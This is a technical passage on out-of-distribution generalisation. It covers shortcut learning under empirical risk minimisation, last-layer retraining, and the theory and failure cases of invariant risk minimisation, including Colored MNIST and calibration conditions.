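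Both halves were equally predictive in that experiment, so ignoring one did not raise the loss. A second experiment is harder for ERM's defenders to explain, because training missed a lower-risk rule that the networks could learn. Shah and colleagues built synthetic data with one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and several complex features that each allowed 100%. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. When the simple feature was absent, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%.

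Kirichenko and colleagues replied that Shah and colleagues had studied predictions, which don't reveal everything in the features. They repeated the joined-image test using other digits, clothing or vehicles as the harder image. When the easy digit matched the label in every training example, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a new linear head on the same features could classify the other digits and the clothing with high accuracy. It could do the same for the vehicles only when the training data contained some exceptions, though exceptions in 1% or 5% of examples were enough.

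Even that remaining case is open to dispute. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines the digits and vehicles and finds that networks do learn the vehicles, if one takes the top-ranked components of the network as its features. Whether a network has learned a feature therefore seems to depend partly on which parts of the network one examines.

The work of Puli, Zhang and colleagues is the best evidence that the objection matters even in easy problems. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), they consider tasks where a stable feature determines the label. The best predictor for the training distribution then uses only that feature and is also correct in new environments, so ERM has the right target. They generated data with 300 coordinates:

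- a stable coordinate equal to the label, which is −1 or 1
- a shortcut coordinate equal to 10 or −10, whose sign matches the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing
- 298 coordinates of random noise

A linear model trained on 1,000 examples had 100% accuracy in training and less than 40% in testing. It correctly classified about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it disagreed.

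Here the model still relied on the shortcut after 50,000 passes through the data, when the training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so too little training doesn't explain the failure. In the earlier unit test with faint animal features, longer training might have solved the problem.

The cause is the particular zero-error solution that gradient descent approaches. An example's margin is the label times the model's output, so a positive margin means a correct answer. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual loss converges towards the direction of the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A weight of 1 on the stable coordinate provides that margin, but the shortcut is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 is enough. Using the shortcut misclassifies the exceptions, but the model can memorise those through the noise coordinates. Memorising them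 takes little extra weight when there are few exceptions and many noise coordinates, but it doesn't help the model classify new examples.

Puli and colleagues prove that under conditions of this kind, the model depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature, even when it has fewer parameters than examples. One condition is that there are enough noise coordinates relative to the number of exceptions. If the number of coordinates is fixed and exceptions keep arriving at the same rate, more data will eventually violate that condition. The result is therefore compatible with the pooled optimum using the stable feature, but it shows that training on a finite dataset that seems large enough can still produce a model that depends more on the shortcut.

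Puli and colleagues keep the pooled data and change the loss. A model that relies on the shortcut has large margins where the shortcut agrees with the label and small ones where it disagrees. Requiring all margins to be equal makes the shortcut useless, and they prove that in their linear problem with fewer coordinates than examples, only the stable feature then receives any weight. Losses that discourage very large margins reduced shortcut learning in several image and text tasks, without shortcut labels in training. These results support pooling, but they also mean that the usual loss and optimiser were part of the problem.

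Whether more data helps depends on what else the input contains. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the rule p that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples and D(p) is the rule's extra log loss per example compared with the best forecast. Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 1,000. If the background matches 90% of the time, the background rule costs 0.47 extra bits per photograph, so the shape rule wins after about 1,900 photographs. If the match is 99%, it takes about 11,000.

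But the same formula predicts that adding still more data can harm generalisation. If the input also contains complex clues to the environment, enough data will justify learning a rule that identifies the environment and applies its local pattern, and that rule may fail in a new environment. Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits with added watermarks, drawn from a different set in each environment. The features the networks used changed with the amount of data much as predicted. Pooling more data is therefore safest when the environment is hard to infer from the input or when knowing it does not help predict the label.

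### What refitting the head requires

If the features are good, the remaining question is how to get a better last layer. After 2022, some researchers found that refitting the last layer helped even when the new data were as unbalanced as the training data, which would have made the remedy very easy to apply. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using the same four datasets as Kirichenko and colleagues. They varied the ratio of exceptions to typical examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the refitting, keeping the amount of data constant.

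Refitting gave significant gains only when the refitting data had a higher share of exceptions than the original training data. The worst-group accuracy of a refitted head was also close to that of a network trained from the start on data with the same ratio, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Hill and colleagues argue that some methods that don't use group labels still balance the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first model gets wrong. That can work only if the data already contain some exceptions, such as cows on sand.

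This confirms the 2022 results but narrows their interpretation. ERM can learn useful features from data dominated by a shortcut, and a small balanced dataset is enough to make use of them, which takes much less effort than balancing the whole training set. However, someone still has to find data in which the unstable correlation is weaker.

Training a new linear head also has limits when the data are balanced. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) studied images that each join a digit and a photograph, with the label determined by the photograph. They replaced one half of the image at a time and measured how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total effect in an ERM network and 81.6% after the head was refitted, compared with 95.6% in a network trained without the digit shortcut.

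Chew and Wang trace the shortfall to a common step that averages each feature over all positions in the image. Before this step, the digit and the photograph affect different positions, so a later layer can separate them, but averaging mixes them. Replacing the average with a trainable weighting of positions, and fitting it together with the head on balanced data, raised the figure to 95.2%. Adding another layer after the average raised it only to 83.0%, as expected if averaging had discarded some of the information. The features may therefore be good enough at one layer but not at the next.

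A head that works in one environment does not necessarily work in another. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes linear heads that recover facts about a scene, such as the positions of animals, from the frozen features of DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model. The heads' predictions had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true values when training and test images had the same visual style, and 0.65 when the styles differed. The features encoded the information in both styles, but in directions that did not match completely.

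The head can also be improved without labels from the new environment, but the gains so far are smaller. Rosenfeld and colleagues rescaled the frozen features so that each training environment had the same mean and covariance, then fitted one head to all the training environments. In a new environment, they used the average of the training adjustments. This raised accuracy by about three percentage points over an ordinary ERM head in each of the four environments of Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, but lowered it by 3.6 points in one environment of another dataset.

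How much a classification head gains from information about the environment depends heavily on the features. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) compares ordinary pooled heads with heads that also receive this information, using frozen features from several pretrained models. With the largest CLIP model, both kinds of head averaged 98.59% accuracy. With a medium-sized DINOv3 model, adding environment information raised accuracy in one environment from 79.58% to 90.78%.

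## The case for invariant risk minimisation

A new head can correct many of ERM's mistakes, but training it requires data in which the unstable correlation is weaker. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses only the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019, argue that the differences between those environments show which features are unreliable. In the cow example, the background matches the animal at different rates in the two countries, so the rate may change again elsewhere. Training should therefore keep only the features on which one head is optimal in every environment.

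The reason to expect such features to keep working is causal. If environments differ because something has interfered with the inputs, while the process that produces the label from its direct causes stays the same, then the label's relation to those causes is the same everywhere, but its relation to its effects can change whenever something disturbs the effects. Arjovsky and colleagues compare this to gravitation. One law describes both a falling apple and the planets, which is a reason to trust it elsewhere. Earlier methods based on this idea searched through subsets of the measured variables, which makes little sense when the variables are pixels, so IRM learns the features instead.

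### One head for every environment

Writing w for the head, IRM solves this problem:

minimise over phi and w: the sum over e in E_tr of R^e(w(phi(x)))

subject to: for every e in E_tr, no other head on phi has lower risk in e than w.

The first line is ERM's objective. For squared loss and cross-entropy, the best head outputs the expected label given the features, so the constraint is equivalent to

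E[Y | phi(X) = h, e] = E[Y | phi(X) = h, e′]

for every pair of training environments and every feature value h that occurs in both. With labels 0 and 1, this expectation is the probability of label 1. A feature value that occurs in only one environment is unconstrained.

Unlike label preservation, IRM's constraint doesn't mention the whole input, so IRM will give up information about the label if using it would require different heads in different environments. Even a constant phi satisfies the constraint when the average label is the same everywhere, so it is the risk term that makes IRM prefer informative features. (If the pooled optimum already satisfies the constraint, the constraint has no effect.)

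### A cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables. X1 is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². Y equals X1 plus noise of variance σ², and X2 equals Y plus noise of variance 1. So X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Least squares gives these coefficients for predicting Y:

| Regressors | Coefficient | Formula | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
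|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 only | on X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 only | on X2 | σ²/(σ² + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | on X1 | 1/(σ² + 1) | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Both | on X2 | σ²/(σ² + 1) | 0.909 | 0.952 |

A least-squares regression on both X1 and X2 weights them by their precision as noisy readings of Y. X2 is the more precise reading, and its advantage grows with σ². Only the regression on X1 alone has the same coefficient in both environments, so it is the only informative regression that satisfies IRM's constraint.

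This choice raises the training error. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the rule 0.0625 X1 + 0.9375 X2, with a mean squared error of 0.94. The rule that predicts Y = X1 has an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so its average error is 16 times as large.

The case for accepting that larger error depends on E_all. Arjovsky and colleagues let new environments change the equations for X1 and X2 in any way, and let the noise variance of Y vary up to a fixed maximum. In an environment that sets X2 to 1,000,000, the pooled rule predicts about 937,500, and its squared error is around 9 × 10¹¹. Any linear rule with some weight on X2 has unbounded error as X2 grows, and any rule that uses only X1, with a coefficient other than 1, has unbounded error as X1 grows. That leaves Y = X1, whose error never exceeds the maximum noise variance. But if X2 remains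 a reading of Y with noise variance 1 in every environment that matters, the pooled rule is much better. The example therefore supports IRM only for someone who expects X2 to become an unreliable reading of Y.

Several older methods also fail here. Minimising the largest training error amounts to reweighting the training environments, and the resulting model still puts a large weight on X2. Requiring features to have the same distribution in every environment excludes X1, because its variance changes. Invariant causal prediction, which looks for regression errors with the same distribution across environments, fails because the noise in Y changes.

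### Turning the constraint into a penalty

Solving the constrained problem exactly would mean finding the best head in every environment for each candidate phi. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises this over phi:

sum over e in E_tr of [ R^e(phi) + λ × (d/dw R^e(w × phi) at w = 1)² ].

Phi outputs the prediction, and the head multiplies it by a number w, fixed at 1. The first term is the ordinary risk. The derivative in the second term shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the risk in environment e. If the loss is convex and the derivative is zero, no other value of w gives a lower risk in that environment. The weight λ sets how much invariance matters relative to training risk, and at λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

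The penalty in IRMv1 changes smoothly. A more obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best head in each environment, can change abruptly. In the linear example, let phi return X1 and c × X2. As c shrinks towards zero, the best head needs an ever larger weight on the second feature, so the distance grows, then drops suddenly to zero at c = 0. Gradient descent would have trouble reaching that point.

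We can check that IRMv1's penalty finds the right rule in this example. For squared loss and a rule f = aX1 + bX2, with s = a + b, the derivative is

2 [ σ²(s² + b² − s − b) + b² ].

This is zero at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0 and s is 0 or 1. That leaves f = 0 and f = X1, and f = X1 has the lower risk. With a single environment, a curve of (s, b) values would satisfy the condition.

The weight λ also has to be large. The pooled rule's squared derivatives add up to about 0.69 and its risks to 1.9, while the risks of the correct rule, f = X1, add up to 30. The correct rule therefore scores better only when λ is above about 41.

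### Colored MNIST

The main experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues uses the red and green digits introduced earlier. Digits 0–4 get one label and digits 5–9 the other, and a random quarter of the labels are then flipped. In the test environment, colour matches the label only 10% of the time, reversing the link seen in training.

| Probability that | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
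| the digit is right | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| the colour is right | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| the digit is right when the two disagree | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

The last row shows why IRM rejects the full image as a representation. When an image's digit and colour point to different labels, the best head in the first training environment gives the digit a 43% chance of being right, and the best head in the second gives it 25%, so no single head is best in both. Colour alone fails in the same way, but the digit alone passes. IRM can detect the unstable feature because of the same disagreement that leaves this dataset without a label-preserving representation.

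| Method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using the digit only | 75% | 75% |

Predicting from colour alone gives 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test environment, so the ERM network relied mostly on colour and probably also memorised some training labels. IRMv1 reached most of the accuracy that a network could achieve without seeing colour.

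The comparison favoured IRM because Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's training settings partly by accuracy in the test environment and chose ERM's arbitrarily, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared loss and 100 random choices of settings for each method, and IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. However, choosing the settings using only the training environments would have selected a network that did worse in the test environment than always predicting zero. IRM's advantage on this dataset therefore seems real, but a user without test data might not obtain it.

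### When the constraint guarantees generalisation

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across enough training environments implies invariance across all environments. They assume that Y is a linear function of hidden stable variables Z1 plus zero-mean noise independent of Z1. The input X is a linear mixture of Z1 and other variables Z2, which may be correlated with the noise in any way. A linear map must be able to recover Z1 from X.

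Let X have d coordinates and let phi be linear with rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent directions. If one head on phi is optimal in about d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, it is optimal in every environment. This difference condition, called linear general position, roughly requires each environment to impose a restriction that the others don't imply. Almost all sets of environments meet it (the exceptions have measure zero).

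With d = 20 and r = 10, the guarantee needs 12 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues used only three in simulations with 20 input coordinates, and IRM usually recovered the correct weights orders of magnitude more accurately than ERM. The number of environments the guarantee needs is therefore sufficient but not always necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues did not find a version of the guarantee for nonlinear representations.

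Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a guarantee for nonlinear ones. They divide the input into a stable part x1 and the rest, x2, and let E_all contain every distribution with a given p(y | x1). They also use a slightly stricter constraint, which requires the whole distribution of Y given phi(X) to match across environments. Every solution of the constrained problem then minimises worst-case risk if:

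- every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments
- the training environments together cover every value of x1
- phi has at least as many dimensions as x1
- for squared loss, the probability density of y given x1 is continuous; for cross-entropy, every value of x1 leaves at least two labels possible

The proof shows that a representation invariant across E_all can depend only on x1. Among predictors that use only x1, the one with the lowest training risk also has the lowest worst-case risk.

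The result depends mostly on the first condition, which assumes that the training environments expose every unstable feature. Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody has yet found what would ensure this in their setting. The second condition requires support overlap only for the stable features, which is much weaker than requiring it for whole inputs. The last condition excludes the original cow example under cross-entropy, because shape determines the label there. The result covers only exact solutions of the constrained problem, so it does not apply to IRMv1.

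### Too few environments

The first condition can easily fail. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model with a label of −1 or 1, some stable features and d_e unstable ones. The features are Gaussian, with means multiplied by the label, and the means and variances of the unstable features differ between environments. If the input is a linear mixture of these features and phi is linear, IRM finds the best stable predictor when there are more than d_e training environments. If there are d_e or fewer and the means are linearly independent, some representation that uses unstable features satisfies the constraint with a lower risk, so IRM selects it.

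The construction finds a combination of unstable features whose relation to the label happens to be the same in every training environment. For example, two background features, u1 and u2, might each have variance 1, with means of 2 and 1 times the label in the first environment and 1 and 2 times the label in the second. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but the sum u1 + u2 has mean 3 times the label and variance 2 in both environments. The best head on the sum is therefore the same in both, so the sum satisfies IRM's constraint just as a stable feature would. That head is right 98% of the time in these two environments, but only 2% of the time in a new environment where the means are −2 and −1 times the label.

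A third training environment with means of 1 and 1 would rule out the sum, and no other direction would then pass. In general, each environment removes one degree of freedom, so the number of environments needed grows with the number of unstable features. This is discouraging for photographs, which may have hundreds of unstable features but come from only a handful of places. It is still better than the original guarantee, which needs more environments as the dimension of the raw input grows.

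Rosenfeld and colleagues' second construction, for nonlinear representations, places a ball around the mean of each training environment in the space of unstable features, large enough to contain nearly all its data. Inside the balls, phi returns only the stable features. Outside them, it returns all the features, and the head uses the unstable ones as ERM would. In training, this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the correct one. With 400 unstable features of variance 1, balls with a radius 22% larger than a typical point's distance from the centre leave out fewer than four training examples in a million, so IRM's penalty is tiny. In a new environment far enough from all the balls, nearly every example falls outside them, and the predictor behaves like ERM's. If the unstable features have reversed strongly enough there, it is wrong on more than about 97% of examples.

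The construction shows that a low penalty is weak evidence of invariance away from the training data, which is where IRM is meant to help. It doesn't show that training would find such a strange predictor. It is consistent with Toyota and Fukumizu, because the exact constraint rules it out. The best head outside the balls differs between environments, but detecting the difference would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with d_e.

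### The gap between the penalty and the constraint

The failures that Kamath and colleagues describe are different because some of them remain with unlimited data and any number of environments. Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, the digit and the colour, and use squared loss with labels −1 and 1. For the original proportions, IRMv1 with a very large λ gives the same answer as the full constraint. They then change the proportions so that the digit matches the label 90% of the time, while the colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In the test environment, the colour matches the label 10% of the time.

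| Predictor | Output when digit and colour agree | Output when they disagree | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 as λ grows without limit | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The outputs are for a digit that indicates label 1, and their signs are reversed for the other label. IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and increasing λ makes it rely on colour even more.

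The full constraint requires the prediction to be correct on average for every feature value. IRMv1 requires only that

E[ f(X)(f(X) − Y) ] = 0

in each environment, which is a single average, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. In the first training environment, images on which digit and colour agree contribute +0.007 to this average, and images on which they disagree contribute −0.007. In the second, the contributions are +0.018 and −0.018. The average is also a linear function of how often the colour is wrong, so a predictor that satisfies the equation in two environments satisfies it in every environment of this kind. That is why adding more environments does not eliminate the false solution.

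The practical harm in this example is modest, because all three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images with these proportions, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. But the example shows that a zero penalty doesn't imply invariance as IRM defines it.

Full IRM can also choose badly when there are several invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which either of two features gives an invariant predictor but no invariant predictor uses both. IRM picks the predictor with the lower training risk, but its worst-case risk is slightly higher (0.50, against 0.47). *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) describes when this ambiguity arises among measured variables with a causal graph. Under two conditions on the environments, a set of variables is invariant exactly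 when it contains all the label's direct causes and none of its direct or indirect effects. Several sets can qualify, and the smallest contains only the direct causes.

Finite samples also cause a problem, because random variation makes the best heads in two samples differ slightly even for a stable feature. Requiring exact invariance would therefore leave only useless predictors. When Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates in a three-environment version by at most 0.005, the only predictor that satisfied the exact IRMv1 constraint was one that always outputs zero. In practice, λ must be large enough to discourage unstable features but small enough to keep the stable ones.

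Kamath and colleagues are more optimistic than Rosenfeld and colleagues about the number of environments needed. If there are finitely many possible inputs and the environments vary smoothly (analytically) with some parameter, almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors under the full constraint. The results differ because finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and an unstable grouping is unlikely to have the same relationship to the label in both environments by coincidence. Continuous features can be mixed in infinitely many proportions, so some mixture will usually have the same relationship to the label in both.

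### What later variants repair

Some variants reduce the number of environments needed. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) drops IRM's objective and uses the average features of each class instead. Under a model like that of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the stable directions are those in which these averages stay fixed across environments. With d_s unstable features, this method needs d_s + 1 environments, which is no better than IRM in the linear case. A second version also uses variances and correlations, and needs only a constant number. Wang (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, extends the first version to k classes, where about d_s/k + 1 environments are enough. Both versions work on the features of an already trained network, so they are compatible with the view that ERM's features are good and its failures come from its head.

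Closing the gap that Kamath and colleagues found requires a stricter test. In *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) train an adversary in each environment to predict the errors Y − g(X) from the variables that the predictor g uses. The adversary can try any function of those variables, including colour in the two-bit example, whereas IRMv1 checks only whether the errors are correlated with the prediction. Two environments can be enough for nonlinear predictors, provided that including any unstable variable changes the best prediction in at least one of them. The method gets this guarantee by letting phi only keep or drop whole variables, which also excludes mixtures like u1 + u2, so it suits tables of measurements better than pixels.

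Other work keeps IRMv1 but changes the penalty. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that the penalty must be small whenever the training risk is small, whatever features the model uses. A large network that uses the background to fit similar training environments closely will therefore receive only a small penalty. They instead square the derivative for each example before averaging, then either give extra weight to the environment with the largest result or add the variance between environments. This is meant to mimic environments more extreme than those in the data.

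They tested the remedy on a version of the linear example with five stable and five unstable features. As the two training environments became more alike, IRMv1's average squared error in the stable weights rose from 0.49 to 1.42. With the first form of the new penalty, it rose from 0.22 to 1.01. Giving the stable features no weight would produce an error of 1, so neither method worked when the environments were most alike. On Colored MNIST, with a larger network than in the original experiment, the second form raised test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%, compared with 30.9% for ERM. With noisy labels, the new penalty isn't zero even for the correct predictor, so it partly penalises noise.

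The choice of λ can also be automated. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) use a second network to set λ during training. This network is trained to maximise the penalty, while phi is trained to minimise the total. With IRM's own form of penalty, this raised worst-environment accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% for recognising smiles in photographs of celebrities, and from 64.3% to 66.7% for classifying land cover from satellite data. The gains are consistent but mostly small, and Wang and colleagues still list more diverse training environments as a direction for future work.

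Any method that searches for exact invariance still faces a computational limit. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables has the same nonzero best linear predictor in two environments, even when both environments' covariances are known exactly. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this efficiently in every case.

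Gu and colleagues propose a compromise between empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and finding the invariant rule. Their method fits the pooled data by least squares but penalises each variable's coefficient according to how much that variable could make predictions differ between environments. With no penalty this is ERM, and with a large enough penalty it recovers the invariant rule under additional conditions. They motivate intermediate penalties with the example of classifying cows and camels. Ignoring the background is best if it will always mislead, but doing so can reduce accuracy in any new environment where the background still matches the animal more than half the time.

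## When invariant and empirical risk minimisation give the same answer

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) gives a different predictor from empirical risk minimisation (ERM) only when IRM's constraint rules out the ERM predictor. This happens on Colored MNIST but not on many other datasets. Jin and colleagues found that on a label-preserving representation, ERM's best head always satisfies IRM's constraint. IRM then doesn't protect against any unstable features in the representation.

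### The proposition and its proof

Jin and colleagues assume that each example arises in three steps: an environment e, then an input x from that environment, then a label from p(y | x, e). They also assume that the environment is readable from the input, so e is a function e(x) and p(y | x, e) = p(y | x, e(x)). Their Proposition 3 has two parts:

- If phi is label-preserving, ERM's best head on phi satisfies IRM's constraint.
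- If phi is also one of IRM's optimal representations, phi and this head together solve IRM's problem.

The proof of the first part is short.

1. For each feature value h, let f*(h) be the prediction with the lowest expected loss when the label follows p(y | phi(x) = h).
2. Take any training environment e and any other head f. Its risk R^e(f(phi(x))) is an average over inputs x from e. For each x, the quantity averaged is the expected loss of f(phi(x)) when the label follows p(y | x, e).
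3. Because phi is label-preserving, p(y | phi(x)) can replace p(y | x, e) in that expected loss.
4. By the choice of f*, the expected loss at each x is now at least as large for f as for f*. Averaging over the inputs from e gives R^e(f(phi(x))) ≥ R^e(f*(phi(x))).
5. This holds for every e, so no head beats f* in any training environment, which is IRM's constraint. Averaging the inequality over environments shows that f* is also ERM's best head.

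The proof doesn't use the assumption that the environment can be read from the input. That assumption ensures that a label-preserving representation exists, because the whole input is then label-preserving. Step 4 requires a head that can choose its prediction separately for each feature value, so the proof doesn't cover more restricted heads, such as linear ones.

The extra condition in the second part holds if phi and the head can be any functions. At every x, f*(phi(x)) is the best prediction even given both x and e. No predictor has a lower training risk, so IRM cannot find a better one.

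### Why IRM has nothing to compare

IRM's constraint applies only at feature values that occur in more than one environment. If phi(x) reveals the environment, no values meet this condition, so the constraint has no effect. Arjovsky (2019) similarly argues in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that the best head for an environment is defined only at the feature values that occur there, so it makes no sense to match the best heads of two environments that share no values.

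IRM could in principle choose a phi that hides the environment by merging feature values from different environments. The constraint would then apply to the merged values. Merging leaves the training risk unchanged if the values have the same label probabilities, and raises it if they don't, because the predictor must then make the same forecast for both. Merging therefore never improves IRM's objective.

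Very small environments make this worse. Most scaffolds in the toxicity task occur in only one molecule, so each of those scaffolds identifies its molecule. The constraint requires that the scaffold add no information about the label once phi(x) is known. For these scaffolds, that means the molecule must add none either, which is sufficiency. Phi(x) must then keep all the label information, including the unstable information the constraint was meant to remove.

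Arjovsky suggests two ways to restore the comparison. One is a weak penalty that pushes features from different environments to overlap, although a strong one can destroy useful information. The other is to restrict the heads, for example to linear functions. A line fitted to a few points gives predictions everywhere, so we can compare two lines even if their points don't overlap. However, this restriction does little if phi is a flexible network, because phi can compute the environment-specific forecast, and the linear head then only has to output it.

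### A stamp on every image

A small change to Colored MNIST disables IRM's constraint. In the original version, IRM rejects colour because, when digit and colour disagree, the digit predicts the label correctly 43% of the time in the first training environment and 25% in the second. If the environment's number, 1 or 2, is printed in the corner of each image, no image can occur in both environments, so a single head can use 43% for images marked 1 and 25% for images marked 2.

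The table gives the lowest loss that one head, shared by both environments, can reach on each representation. Log loss is in bits per image.

| What phi keeps | Meets IRM's constraint | Average training accuracy | Log loss, environment 1 | Log loss, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Yes | 75% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Digit and colour | No | 85% | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Digit, colour and stamp | Yes | 85% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

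The stamp itself lowers the average loss by only about 0.012 bits, which is I(Y; E | X) for the unstamped images. But it also lets IRM use colour, and a predictor that uses digit, colour and stamp has a loss 0.31 bits lower than one that uses the digit alone. IRM therefore selects the same predictor as ERM.

That predictor follows colour whenever digit and colour disagree. In the test environment, colour matches the label only 10% of the time, so the predictor scores 10% if the test images carry stamp 1 or 2. If they carry a new stamp, 3, the training data don't determine the head's predictions, but a head that still follows colour also scores 10%. A predictor that followed the digit instead would score 75%.

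If a few stamps were wrong, this representation would again violate the exact constraint, because images stamped 1 could then come from either environment. In practice this might not help much, because if one stamp in 2,000 were wrong, a training set of 50,000 images would contain about 25 wrong stamps, and a penalty estimated from so few images would be mostly noise.

### The general condition

Label preservation is sufficient for ERM and IRM to agree, but not necessary. The exact condition involves calibration. A predictor f is calibrated in environment e if

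E[ Y | f(X) = a, e ] = a

for every output a that occurs there. For instance, of the patients to whom f gives a 0.9 probability of illness, 90% should be ill. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, connect this property to invariance. Suppose the true rate among those patients is 0.85 at one hospital and 0.95 at another. The features behind the forecast then mean different things at the two hospitals, which suggests that their relation to illness is unstable.

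For squared loss or log loss with unrestricted heads, the pooled optimum satisfies IRM's constraint exactly when it is calibrated in every training environment. The argument has two directions:

- Suppose f(x) = w(phi(x)), and w is the best head on phi in every environment. Then E[Y | phi(X) = h, e] = w(h) for every h that occurs in e. Averaging over all the values h with w(h) = a gives E[Y | f(X) = a, e] = a, so f is calibrated.
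- Suppose f is calibrated in every environment. Take f itself as the representation, with a head that passes its value through unchanged. The output a is already the expected label given a, so no other head does better in any environment.

If IRM and ERM give the environments the same weights, they minimise the same training risk, but IRM does so over a smaller set of predictors. If the ERM solution is calibrated in every training environment, it also solves the IRM problem. Otherwise, the IRM solution has a higher training risk.

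The pooled optimum is always calibrated on the pooled data, but it may be miscalibrated in individual environments, with errors that cancel in the pool. When digit and colour agree on an unstamped image, it assigns a probability of 0.944 to the label they indicate. The correct probability is 0.923 in the first environment and 0.964 in the second. When the images are stamped, the predictor can output the correct probability in each environment.

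The earlier example with the feature u shows that calibration is weaker than label preservation. The label equals u in one environment and 1 − u in the other. Without the marker that identifies the environment, the pooled forecast is 0.5 for both values of u, which is right on average in each environment. ERM and IRM both give 0.5, although no label-preserving representation exists.

IRMv1's penalty constrains only one average per environment, so it doesn't enforce calibration. Wald and colleagues replace it with a penalty that is zero only if the predictor is calibrated in every training environment. In the two-bit problem where IRMv1 relies on colour, only the digit rule and a constant predictor make the new penalty zero.

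Wald and colleagues also trained 300 models on Colored MNIST, using ERM, IRM and their own method. Accuracy in the test environment had a correlation of −0.92 with calibration error, measured on held-out data from the training environments, and −0.59 with the IRMv1 penalty. Calibration error therefore seems useful for identifying models that will do poorly in the test environment on this dataset. It would not identify them on the stamped version, where the predictor that follows colour is perfectly calibrated in both training environments.

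### Where the condition holds

Under covariate shift, the expected label for an input x is the same in every environment where x occurs. The pooled optimum outputs that expected label, so it is calibrated everywhere. Arjovsky argues that covariate shift is usually the right description of photographs labelled by people. If annotators judge each photograph by looking at it and follow the same procedure everywhere, the expected label doesn't depend on where the photograph came from. It can depend on the source when the label isn't judged from the input, as when an X-ray is labelled with a biopsy result.

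The condition also holds if the environment can be identified from the input, because E[Y | x] and E[Y | x, e] are then equal. Each input occurs in only one environment, so its label probabilities cannot conflict across environments, however much the labelling rule differs between them. This case is therefore indistinguishable from covariate shift in the training data.

In zero-error problems, some function of the input gives the correct label for every example that can occur in training. The pooled optimum then equals the label, so it is calibrated in every environment. The cow example is a zero-error problem because shape determines the label. Its pooled optimum also satisfies IRM's constraint, so a network that relies on grass has failed to reach the optimum that both methods share.

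Large networks can create a similar situation on their training samples, even when the labels are noisy, by memorising the labels. The IRMv1 penalty then vanishes, as the result by Yoshida and Slavakis implies. For squared loss, the penalty depends on the average of f(x)(f(x) − y), which is zero once f(x) = y for every example. For cross-entropy, an example with margin m contributes −m/(1 + e^m) to the derivative that the penalty squares. If every margin is 10, the derivative is about −0.00045 and its square is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Even with λ = 10,000, the penalty adds only 0.002 per environment to the objective.

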